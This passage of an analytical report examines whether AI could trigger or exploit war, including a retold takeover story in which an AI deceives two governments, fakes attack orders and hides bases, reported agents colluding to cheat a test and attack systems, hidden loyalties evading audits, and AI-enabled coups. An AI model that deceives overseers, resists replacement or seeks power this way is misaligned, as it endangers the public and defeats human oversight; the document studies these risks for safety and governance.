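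That difference could decide whether a country attacks. In the earlier example of two countries that could each strike first, striking had a lower expected loss than waiting once the chance of an enemy attack passed 30 percent. A reassurance the leader trusted as genuine would bring the leader's estimate of that chance below 30 percent, while one dismissed as a possible deepfake would leave it above. Secure lines and codes can prove who sent a message but not that the sender is telling the truth, so even after a perfectly authenticated reassurance, the leader would estimate a 21 percent chance of an attack.

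## Would an AI system seeking power want a war?

Whoever tricks two countries into fighting each other needs some way to gain from it. Some writers on AI safety worry that an AI system could be that third party, because a major war might cripple the governments and companies that would otherwise stop it from taking over. A takeover means the seizure of lasting, unaccountable control over a state or the world. The argument that an AI system would start a war for this reason rests on five premises:

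1. A capable AI system has aims that nobody intended, and it would gain by holding power.
2. It can pursue those aims without anyone stopping it.
3. Working institutions are its main obstacle, and war weakens them.
4. It can bring a war about at a risk that is tolerable by its own standards.
5. The system and everything it runs on survive, and it ends up better placed than before.

An AI system could instead exploit a war that governments had started on their own. It would not need the ability to start one, but the other four premises would still have to hold. This version is easier to believe because the system would not have to plant evidence that might expose it, and governments at war have their own reasons to hand more work to AI. But the system could not choose the war, which might destroy the data centers it ran on.

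### Clymer's scenario

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a takeover in which war serves a definite purpose. A company's training slowly changes the aims of its AI system, U3, and nobody notices because U3 reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. U3 passes its safety tests, takes control of the company's computers and spreads copies of itself to other countries, including China and Russia. It could wait for governments to put it in charge of their armies, but rival AI systems are improving every day, so it chooses a faster and more violent route.

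U3 develops biological weapons that could destroy modern society. The weapons would not reach nuclear submarine crews or pilots in sealed shelters, who could then bomb the industrial bases that U3 is building in secret. U3 therefore gets the United States and China to use up their weapons on each other first. Over about four months, it deceives each government about the other's plans, then fakes an order for an American warship off Taiwan to attack a Chinese base. The president is surprised but goes along with the attack, and Congress authorizes the war. Within two weeks, both countries have fired most of their long-range conventional missiles.

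U3 hopes for a full nuclear war but doesn't get one, partly because security officials are suspicious of how the war started. It releases its biological weapons anyway. When the surviving militaries look for its bases, they have few missiles left, and they waste many of those on decoys. By January 2027, only 3 percent of the world's people are alive.

Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare, not a prediction, and admits that its guesses are "probably wildly off". The story can show that the five premises fit together, but not that they are likely to be true. It also suggests that an AI system might need a great deal of power before starting a war. U3 already controls its developer's computers, has access to both governments' secrets and has a weapon that could end civilization. Even then, it expects to win without a war and starts one only to improve its odds. The war also harms U3, because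 it has copies in Chinese data centers and the fighting destroys some of China's data centers.

### Aims and oversight

In this argument, an AI system has an aim if it chooses actions that reliably lead toward some result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned system must be conscious to be dangerous.

The usual reason to expect such a system to seek power is that power helps with almost any aim. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes power and resources as a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning that systems with very different final aims would all find them useful. A system that aimed to make money and one that aimed to prove theorems could both achieve more if they had extra computers and nobody could switch them off.

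This reasoning is weaker for systems with short-term aims. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an advanced AI system might not have long-term goals. A system that aimed only to finish today's task would gain little from controlling a state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

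Testing may not settle the question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a smart misaligned system could work out that behaving well during training and for some time afterward would let it gain power later. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence when the system is more capable.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) provides more direct evidence that AI agents can escape supervision. It reports that the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood found hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together for days, over an unapproved channel, to cheat on a test and attack another company's systems. The agents were trying to get a better score, which is very different from seeking lasting power, but people failed to stop them in time.

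Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

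A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano knows the technology and the companies unusually well, so his warning deserves serious attention, but the figures are his personal judgment.

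They also cover takeover by any route, so they provide evidence about the first two premises but almost none about war. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström 2026) summarizes the route Christiano described to Patel. In that scenario, AI agents take control of the company that built them and copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. The summary does not mention a war between countries.

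### What war does to the institutions in the way

On Christiano's route, the AI must first get past its own company's security, which a war would not obviously weaken. A war might even strengthen it, because a government at war would probably guard its data centers, disconnect important networks and hunt for saboteurs. In Clymer's story, officials are suspicious within two weeks. Major wars have also tended to make governments more powerful. Britain and the United States, for example, both took far more control over industry during the Second World War.

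But a government watching for foreign enemies may blame them for what its own software has done. U3 plants evidence that a hacker tampered with it in case it is discovered, an excuse that would be much more believable in wartime. Secrecy would also keep out journalists and independent testers who might notice a problem, and officials would be reluctant to shut down a system that seemed to be helping them win.

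War could also weaken human control by giving AI more to do. Singer says American and Israeli forces used AI in the war with Iran to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and divide up thousands of strikes. US forces alone hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Iran used AI for its own targeting. A country that stopped using AI during such a war because of a worrying but unclear sign of misalignment might lose to one that kept using it.

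Singer thinks leaders will still keep nuclear decisions for themselves. Even if that is right, an AI system that handled much of a military's intelligence, logistics and conventional targeting could become very powerful without controlling any nuclear weapons.

Governments may give AI this work without a war, though. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast AI progress, the United States is racing China, and a misaligned AI system persuades officials that national security requires them to use it more widely. It eventually gains so much influence over the government that a shutdown becomes unlikely (summarized in TBPN Digest, 2025). The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point in another interview with Patel, saying that countries afraid of falling behind will keep expanding their military AI, and that people might lose the power to stop these systems without realizing it.

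A long, tense arms race could therefore give an AI system most of the advantages of a war without endangering its data centers. This is a serious problem for the argument that such a system would want a war, because the system would benefit from governments' fear of war but could lose a great deal if one broke out.

### Keeping the war under control

An AI system that started a war might not be able to stop it from becoming nuclear. It would have no past nuclear wars to learn from, and the outcome would depend on a few frightened leaders with very little time. Singer expects the first direct clashes between opposing military AI systems to be unpredictable, because no country will reveal what its AI can do. A system that had broken into both sides' networks would know more than either government, but it would still have to predict how people would react. In Clymer's scenario, even U3, an AI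 vastly smarter than any person, cannot bring about the nuclear war it hopes for.

Starting a limited war might be enough for the system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a government might attack a rival's superintelligence project because it thought it could contain the fighting, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. An AI system could reason the same way, and it might well be right. India and Pakistan, for example, kept their fighting limited in May 2025.

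Still, even a limited war between the United States and China could seriously harm an AI system. If the war were about AI, data centers would be obvious targets, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect in their account of how rivals might sabotage each other's projects. If it were about Taiwan, it could destroy the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips.

An AI system seeking power might achieve more with a threat than with a war. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI system able to produce biological weapons that could kill most people would be "playing at the level of the superpowers" in mutual deterrence. It could demand more computers, or a promise not to shut it down, without having to hurt anyone.

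To make such a threat, however, the system would have to reveal itself, and governments would start looking for the computers it ran on. They might also doubt that it would carry out the threat. People might believe that an automated retaliation system would launch because it has no concern for its own survival, but a system seeking lasting power would need to survive. If it still needed people to keep its electricity on, killing most of them would defeat its purpose. Governments could try to make a deal with it, but whichever side was growing stronger could break its promises later, a problem Cotton-Barratt describes between countries.

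### Electricity, chips and people

Even an uncontrolled nuclear war would probably leave some people alive. For a 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether an AI system could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change, not whether it would try. Vermeer, the lead author, explains the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

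They concluded that humanity would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. They considered engineered diseases and very powerful greenhouse gases more plausible ways to cause extinction, although an AI system would find either immensely difficult.

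Extinction is a much stricter test than takeover. A war that left a billion people alive but no working governments might allow an AI system to take control, yet humanity would still have survived by the RAND study's standard. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in reply to RAND that losing control is the decisive step, because an AI system that had already taken over could kill people later, even with simple technology.

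The RAND team also identified four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction. The system would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems (such as the means to launch nuclear weapons), persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people. A system that sought only to rule would not need to aim for extinction, but it might well need to carry on without people after a nuclear war.

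AI systems run on electricity from grids that people operate and repair. According to AI Impacts, their specialized chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few companies at each step and a lot of knowledge that engineers pass on in person. AI Impacts concludes that an AI system that killed everyone would probably doom itself. A nuclear war would kill fewer people, but it would destroy power stations, ports and factories.

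Suppose an AI system has a million chips of evenly spread ages, and each chip lasts six years. It loses about 167,000 a year. If it needs at least 100,000 to carry out its plans, it has a little over five years to start making its own. If a war destroys 80 percent of the chips at the start, the system has only three years and must build its factories in a ruined economy.

The system could prepare for this before the war. U3 fills its hidden bases with batteries, chips and machinery, and recruits criminals and members of cults to work there. AI Impacts considers both ideas and replies that people would notice an AI system testing its own chip factories and power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. Winning over everyone with the necessary skills would also be much harder than winning over a small group, because those people are scattered around the world. However,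 the system would not need a complete chip industry when the war began, as long as it was confident of building one before its existing chips wore out.

Estimates of how long an AI system would need to become independent of people differ enormously. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that robots could build the necessary industry in around a year, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. It adds that this industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide.

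The journalist Timothy Lee, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gives less than a 10 percent chance that AI will be able to do without people within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and has found that such projects always take longer than people expect. That is a good reason to doubt the one-year estimate, but human engineers built those machines, and AI systems that were much better at engineering might work far faster.

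An AI system that seeks lasting power has a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war as long as it still needs people. If it advised a government in a crisis, it might recommend restraint because a nuclear exchange would destroy the electricity supply it depends on.

### Patient systems and hurried ones

An AI system that expected to gain control peacefully would have little reason to risk a war. It could make itself useful and wait while companies and armies came to depend on it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* also suggests that an AI system might do better by gaining power inside other countries than by going to war.

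The risk of nuclear escalation that an AI system would accept therefore depends on its chance of taking over without a war. Suppose it would have a 70 percent chance of taking over in a limited war, but only a 5 percent chance if the war turned nuclear, because the system would lose most of its computers. The table shows how high the risk of nuclear escalation could be before the system would do better by avoiding war.

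| Chance of taking over without a war | Highest nuclear risk at which starting a war still improves its chances |
|---|---|
| 65% | 8% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 77% |

An AI system with a good chance of gaining power peacefully should avoid war unless it is very sure it can keep the fighting limited. A system with little chance of gaining power peacefully might start a war that would probably turn nuclear.

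An AI system might have poor prospects because its developers were about to replace it. If its successor had different aims, waiting could mean losing its only chance. It might also hurry because people were getting better at detecting misaligned AI, or because a rival AI system was catching up, as with U3. A moderately capable system with little time left could therefore be more willing to gamble than a much more capable one that had time to wait.

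But a system with little time left would find it harder to start a war. U3 spends about four months deceiving the two governments, and a model that its developers planned to retire in a few weeks would not have that long. Such a model could probably act faster by copying itself to computers outside its developers' control, or by interfering with its successor's training so that the successor shared its aims. Exploiting a war that had already begun would also be faster than starting one.

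### Multiplying the premises

If the five premises are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who disagree only moderately about each premise can reach very different conclusions about the whole argument.

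| Chance that each premise is true | All five true (the AI system causes a war) | All except the one about causing a war (it exploits a war that has already begun) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 66% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 6% |

The last column applies only if a major war has already started. If there were a 10 percent chance of such a war, the 41 percent would become about 4 percent.

The premises are not independent, though. An AI system smart enough to escape supervision would also be more likely to be able to start a war and to survive one. Suppose there is an even chance that the system is vastly more capable than people. If it is, each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each premise then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three would give 12.5 percent. But the correct chance that all three are true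 is 36.5 percent, because they tend to be true or false together.

Other routes to takeover complicate the calculation further. In the earlier example, each of the five premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true. Suppose that an AI system takes over through war whenever all five are true and it has no easier option. There is a 64 percent chance that the system seeks power and nobody can stop it. Suppose also that in three-quarters of those cases it could take over peacefully, and would do so.

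The chance of a takeover through war then falls from 33 percent to about 8 percent, because the system rarely needs a war, but the chance of any takeover rises from 33 percent to about 56 percent. Closing off the peaceful routes would reverse both changes. A takeover would become less likely overall, but an AI system that still sought one would have more reason to start a war.

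## War as an opening for people to seize power with AI

A president, a group of officers or the managers of an AI company could also use a war to take power with the help of AI systems, even if those systems have no aims of their own and do exactly what they are told. A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually in the armed forces, to remove its leader. In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally removes the limits on their power, for example by closing parliament.

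### Why seizing power takes many people

A ruler needs other people to arrest opponents, guard television stations, read intercepted messages and run the ministries. These people can refuse, stall or warn the other side, and they watch each other before deciding. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's work to argue that military units are more likely to obey plotters who visibly have control and seem to have support.

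Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 12 percent. If AI systems replace 15 of them, the plot needs only five people, and the chance that all five go along is 59 percent. Real commanders influence each other, so support for a coup can grow or collapse very quickly, but a plotter who needs fewer of them still faces less risk of being refused.

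South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law failed partly because he lacked willing helpers. He declared it late on December 3, 2024, and accused opposition lawmakers of being "anti-state" forces who sympathized with North Korea. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to overturn the decree, which lasted about six hours, according to ABC News' *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, said the lawmakers could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Armed robots that obeyed only Yoon might have kept the lawmakers out.

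### AI in place of accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways around this need for cooperation. Davidson discussed the report in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

The most open method is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A head of government could defend each step as a way to save money or soldiers' lives. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and many armies require them to. An AI system trained to obey its commander will refuse such an order only if its developers also trained it to do so.

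A second method is to hide the AI's loyalty. A company's managers could train a model that seems to serve its customers but secretly serves the managers. Military robots running on that model could pass the army's tests and join a coup months later. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a model with a hidden loyalty might also build it into later models.

Hidden loyalties in an AI model are hard to detect by questioning it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models that researchers deliberately built with such loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models caught few of them, even when they knew whom the models served. Checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples, but they would help less if the managers behind the plot also decided which data the auditors saw.

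The third method is to keep the strongest models for a small group. Officials or executives with exclusive access could use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. They would have more capable help than any rival, without the risk that human staff would leak their plans to journalists.

A foreign enemy might also take over an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on such an army could give the attacker control of its weapons, whereas most attacks can only disable an army.

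The three kinds of plotter start with different advantages, so AI and war would help them in different ways.

| Who wants power | What they already have | What AI could supply | What war could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of government | Legal command of the armed forces | Forces that would carry out illegal orders | Emergency powers and a reason to automate |
| A military faction | Troops and weapons | Planning with fewer accomplices, control of other units' drones | Bigger budgets and more secrecy |
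| A company's management | The strongest models | Hidden loyalties in systems the army buys | Urgent contracts with less testing |

### What war adds

Many constitutions let a government do things in an emergency that would otherwise be illegal, such as detaining people without trial. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a study of 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments, argues that these powers give leaders a reason to invite a crisis.

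On December 4, 2026, an appeals court found that former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol had approved a drone operation to provoke North Korea and create the conditions for martial law. The North had accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times in October 2024 to drop propaganda leaflets. The court interpreted the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly than the lower court had, and cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term...*). Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of trash-carrying balloons that North Korea had sent south.

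Tensions rose, but the two armies did not clash, and Yoon declared martial law without the crisis he had wanted. A leader who could convincingly fake an attack might not need the enemy to react. He would need to convince his own parliament and public, who have no satellites or intercepts to check the evidence against.

War also makes it easier to hide a plot and harder to object to one. An army that urgently needs drones will test them less, and the Pentagon can already waive any testing rule that is not written into law. If the contracts are secret, few people can ask whose orders the software follows. An engineer who does ask may be accused of helping the enemy, as may a lawmaker who votes against emergency funding.

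International IDEA's *Conducting elections during war* finds that most countries at war have also postponed elections. Britain put off the election due in 1940 until 1945, when voters removed Winston Churchill, and Israel delayed its 1973 election until December 31, after the Yom Kippur War. The United States held elections during its Civil War and both world wars. A delay can be legitimate, because people may be unable to vote safely or may have fled their homes. But a leader with an automated army could keep finding reasons to delay, and would have less to fear from soldiers who wanted to vote.

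### What past wars did

The historical record only partly supports the idea that war invites coups. Foreign conflict seems to protect leaders from their own armies. *External threats and political survival* (Arbatli and Arbatli, 2016) found that between 1960 and 2000, a country in a militarized confrontation with another state was about 60 percent less likely to have a coup attempt the following year. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) also found that the risk of a coup falls during long conflicts between states. It argues that such conflicts close off many of the ways elites plot, and it found no evidence that war raises the risk.

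Civil wars have the opposite effect. Sudduth's *Who Punishes the Leader?* cites earlier research which found that coup attempts are about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, and that nearly one in four attempts since 1950 took place during one. Sudduth found that when a war goes badly, leaders who share the blame for starting it are more likely to face a coup from outside their inner circle, often from junior officers. In Sierra Leone in 1992, Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers overthrew President Joseph Momoh, who had sent them without proper pay, training or weapons to fight rebels.

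Robots would not mutiny over heavy losses in a badly run war. An automated army could therefore protect a leader from coups and remove one of the few ways to oust a leader who refuses to end a losing war.

A war can also weaken a democracy without a coup. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) compares countries involved in 135 conflicts since 1948 with others that stayed at peace. An index of democracy was about 3 percent lower in the countries at war when the conflict began and 13 percent lower ten years later, although the median conflict lasted only three years. In the first year, the chance that a new leader would take power by irregular means, such as a coup, rose by 10 percentage points from a base of 3.8 percent, though some of this increase may come from coups that set off a rebellion in the same year. The chance that the government would suspend the constitution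 rose by 16 points from a base of 5 percent.

Civil wars made up 78 percent of the conflicts behind these averages. Wars between states did not weaken democracy. Among democracies, the damage was concentrated in those with low government spending, which the study uses as a sign of a weak state. Countries that became less democratic during a war were no more likely to win it, which weakens the case of leaders who claim they must rule without limits to win.

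Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, based on data from 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. If the usual risk were 4 percent a year, for example, it would rise to 7 percent. The declarations probably do not cause all of the difference, because leaders who already want more power may be more likely to declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* counts 115 unlawful declarations out of 853, or about 13 percent. Unlawful declarations are more common where a second chamber of parliament must approve an emergency, perhaps only because this requirement gives leaders another rule to break.

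A long threat may damage democracy more than a foreign war does. Karreth, Tir and Gibler argue in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals* that a lasting threat to a country's territory concentrates power in its executive and weakens its democratic institutions. *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes* links such threats to rule by groups of officers. A years-long AI arms race might have similar effects, although both studies are about disputes over land.

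This record is fairly reassuring about a war between the United States and China, since foreign wars have tended to make coups less likely and have left most democracies intact. But no two major nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, and the United States appears only twice in Benmelech and Monteiro's data. The protection against coups may also depend on armies being human. Soldiers at a distant front cannot easily march on the capital, and their officers are busy. Someone who controls the software of an automated army could redirect it from an office, however far away the fighting is.

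### What nuclear weapons would give a usurper

Nuclear weapons are of little use for taking over one's own country. Few people would believe a usurper's threat to destroy a rebellious city, because the city is part of what the usurper wants to rule. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hard-liners that included the defense minister declared a state of emergency, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and took away his nuclear briefcase. The coup collapsed within three days, largely because troops would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament, and control of the world's largest nuclear arsenal did not help the plotters with either group.

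A military faction that seized a missile base might still lack the codes needed to use the weapons, and a company's managers would start with no authority over them. A president who staged a self-coup would already have that authority. In the United States, the president's codes identify who is giving an order, but they don't show whether that person still lawfully holds office. If two people claimed to be president, officers would have to decide which one to obey, possibly within minutes. A foreign government that saw nuclear forces receiving conflicting orders might put its own nuclear forces on alert.

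Nuclear weapons are more useful to a usurper against foreign governments, which would be very reluctant to invade a nuclear-armed country to restore its lawful leaders. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's elected government in October 1999, three months after the country's fighting with India at Kargil and 17 months after its first nuclear tests. The Commonwealth suspended Pakistan, but no country tried to reverse the coup by force. Governments rarely use force to reverse coups even in countries without nuclear weapons, so Pakistan's weapons may have made little difference. Nuclear weapons would matter more to a usurper whose AI frightened other countries enough to consider an attack.

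A usurper who also wanted to rule other countries would still face their nuclear weapons, and so would have a motive to look for a way to destroy those weapons in a first strike.

### Safeguards and the cost to defense

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to make and enforce rules against using their models for a coup, check the models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups so that no small group has exclusive access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

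If these rules worked, AI could make coups harder than they are today. Plotters who can replace a soldier for refusing an illegal order could not easily replace a whole army of robots running a model that had learned to refuse such orders. But a flaw in that model would affect every robot running it, which is one reason to use several suppliers.

Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of AI would help only if no single coalition could disable every way of recovering. For instance, if three companies supplied an army's drones but one office installed all the updates, whoever ran that office could control all three fleets.

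The main objection to such checks is that they could slow a country's defense. A country could lose a battle while its drones waited for a legal opinion, and an enemy might trick a drone into treating a lawful order as illegal. Past efforts to prevent coups have often weakened armies. Powell (2017) notes that rulers who fear coups often let their regular forces weaken while keeping well-armed units to protect themselves. *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, in Chicago Policy Review, describes research by Vipin Narang and Caitlin Talmadge that starts from the hypothesis that governments preoccupied with coups are less likely to win wars against other states.

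The comparison is imperfect because those rulers were protecting themselves from their armies, while the proposals for AI are also meant to protect the country from its ruler. A government could apply the strictest checks to orders to use force at home, since such orders seldom matter in fighting off a foreign attack. It might, for example, require both parliament and a court to approve any use of armed robots inside the country, while leaving commanders at the front free to act.

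Software updates are the hardest case. An army at war may need to update its drones every few days to keep up with the enemy's jamming and decoys. If each update needed a two-week audit, the drones would always be several versions behind, but a single unchecked update could change whom they obey. Requiring two separate agencies to approve each update would be much faster than an audit, but it would do little good if the second agency approved updates without checking them.

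## Which risks the agreements and safeguards reach

Domestic checks on military software protect a country from its own leaders and companies. Preventing a nuclear war also depends on what rival governments do with AI, and so far they have promised each other little. Most of their promises concern only the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

| Date | Who | What they promised or asked for | Legal force |
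|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | None |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards | A law, but one that states a policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and oversight of all NC3 systems | None |
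| September 2026 | United States and China | Talks about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | None |

The 2022 promise is the broadest because it also covers warnings and advice, as General Cotton's later promise to the Senate does. The three governments made it shortly before that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. They have never published a list of the actions they consider critical.

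In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower agreement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which the UN General Assembly quoted in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This keeps the decision with a leader, but doesn't ensure that the leader has the time or independent evidence to make it well. Both countries could let AI write every report that reaches their leaders and still keep the promise. A later president could also drop it without anyone's approval.

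Section 1638 of the American defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 says AI should not weaken three safeguards: the way the weapons function, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision. None of these would stop an order that the president gave because of a false report. The section also sets no penalty. Senator Edward Markey and others introduced a bill in 2023 that would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

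Governments may also mean different things by human control. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that some may mean a human in the loop and others a human "on the loop", who supervises a machine and can stop it. If that person loses contact with the machine, it goes ahead. The meaning of NC3 also varies. China uses the term mainly for the software in its technical command systems, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for warning, planning and deciding. A joint rule about AI in NC3 could therefore cover much more equipment in the United States than in China.

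### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, though the whole resolution is only a recommendation. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies. The Assembly listed several dangers that the US-China statement leaves out, including automation bias, hallucinations and shorter decision times.

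In November, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8 in favour of Mexico's draft resolution. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed it or abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi.

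The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which its delegation called a step toward "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The same worry may explain its vote on the nuclear resolution, but it does not explain the British and French votes. According to the United Nations, neither country was among the five opponents or five abstainers when the Assembly adopted the broader text. Britain and France may have objected to the nuclear resolution's opening line, which says that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can absolutely guarantee they won't be used. All three countries had promised human control three years earlier, so a vote against the nuclear resolution is poor evidence that a government wants to automate its launches.

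The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026. The broader resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). In October the UN announced a new initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains nothing about AI. Its members could address the subject at a review conference, as in 2026, but these conferences decide by consensus, so a single nuclear power can block any sentence it opposes. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to agree on a final document. Even a successful conference would produce political commitments and would not change the treaty.

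Countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons have a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, its 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

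### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own account of what the two had settled. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account, also quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

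The next round of US-China talks was due in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). As of November 17, the talks had not taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is unclear whether the talks took place before the month ended.

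The channel could help in a nuclear emergency, though it is not specifically for one. If AI agents at an American company broke into a Chinese military network without anyone telling them to, China might think an American attack had begun, and a prompt explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington could only report an incident it knew about. OpenAI's agents worked together for days on the attack that METR and Redwood investigated, and a government might learn of a similar attack only when the victim complained.

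### Protection against false alarms

An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from launching weapons on its own does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. None of the commitments in the table limits how much a warning center may rely on AI. Some much older agreements help more. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war. In 1988 they agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance. China is not a party to either agreement. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a center where their officers would share warning data, but it never opened.

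Governments can also act on their own. In a fail-safe review, independent experts examine a country's nuclear weapons, warning systems and command links for ways that an accident, a mistake or an intruder could lead to a launch. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. Such a review suits equipment that stays in service for decades. If the military replaced its AI models every few months, a two-year review would mostly examine software no longer in use.

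A risk assessment before each new program enters service would deal with that problem. The Federation of American Scientists proposed one in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which draws on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, adds that nuclear systems need their own testing rules, and that these should cover deliberate attacks on the software. Shanahan goes further and wants governments to apply the precautionary principle, because no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis.

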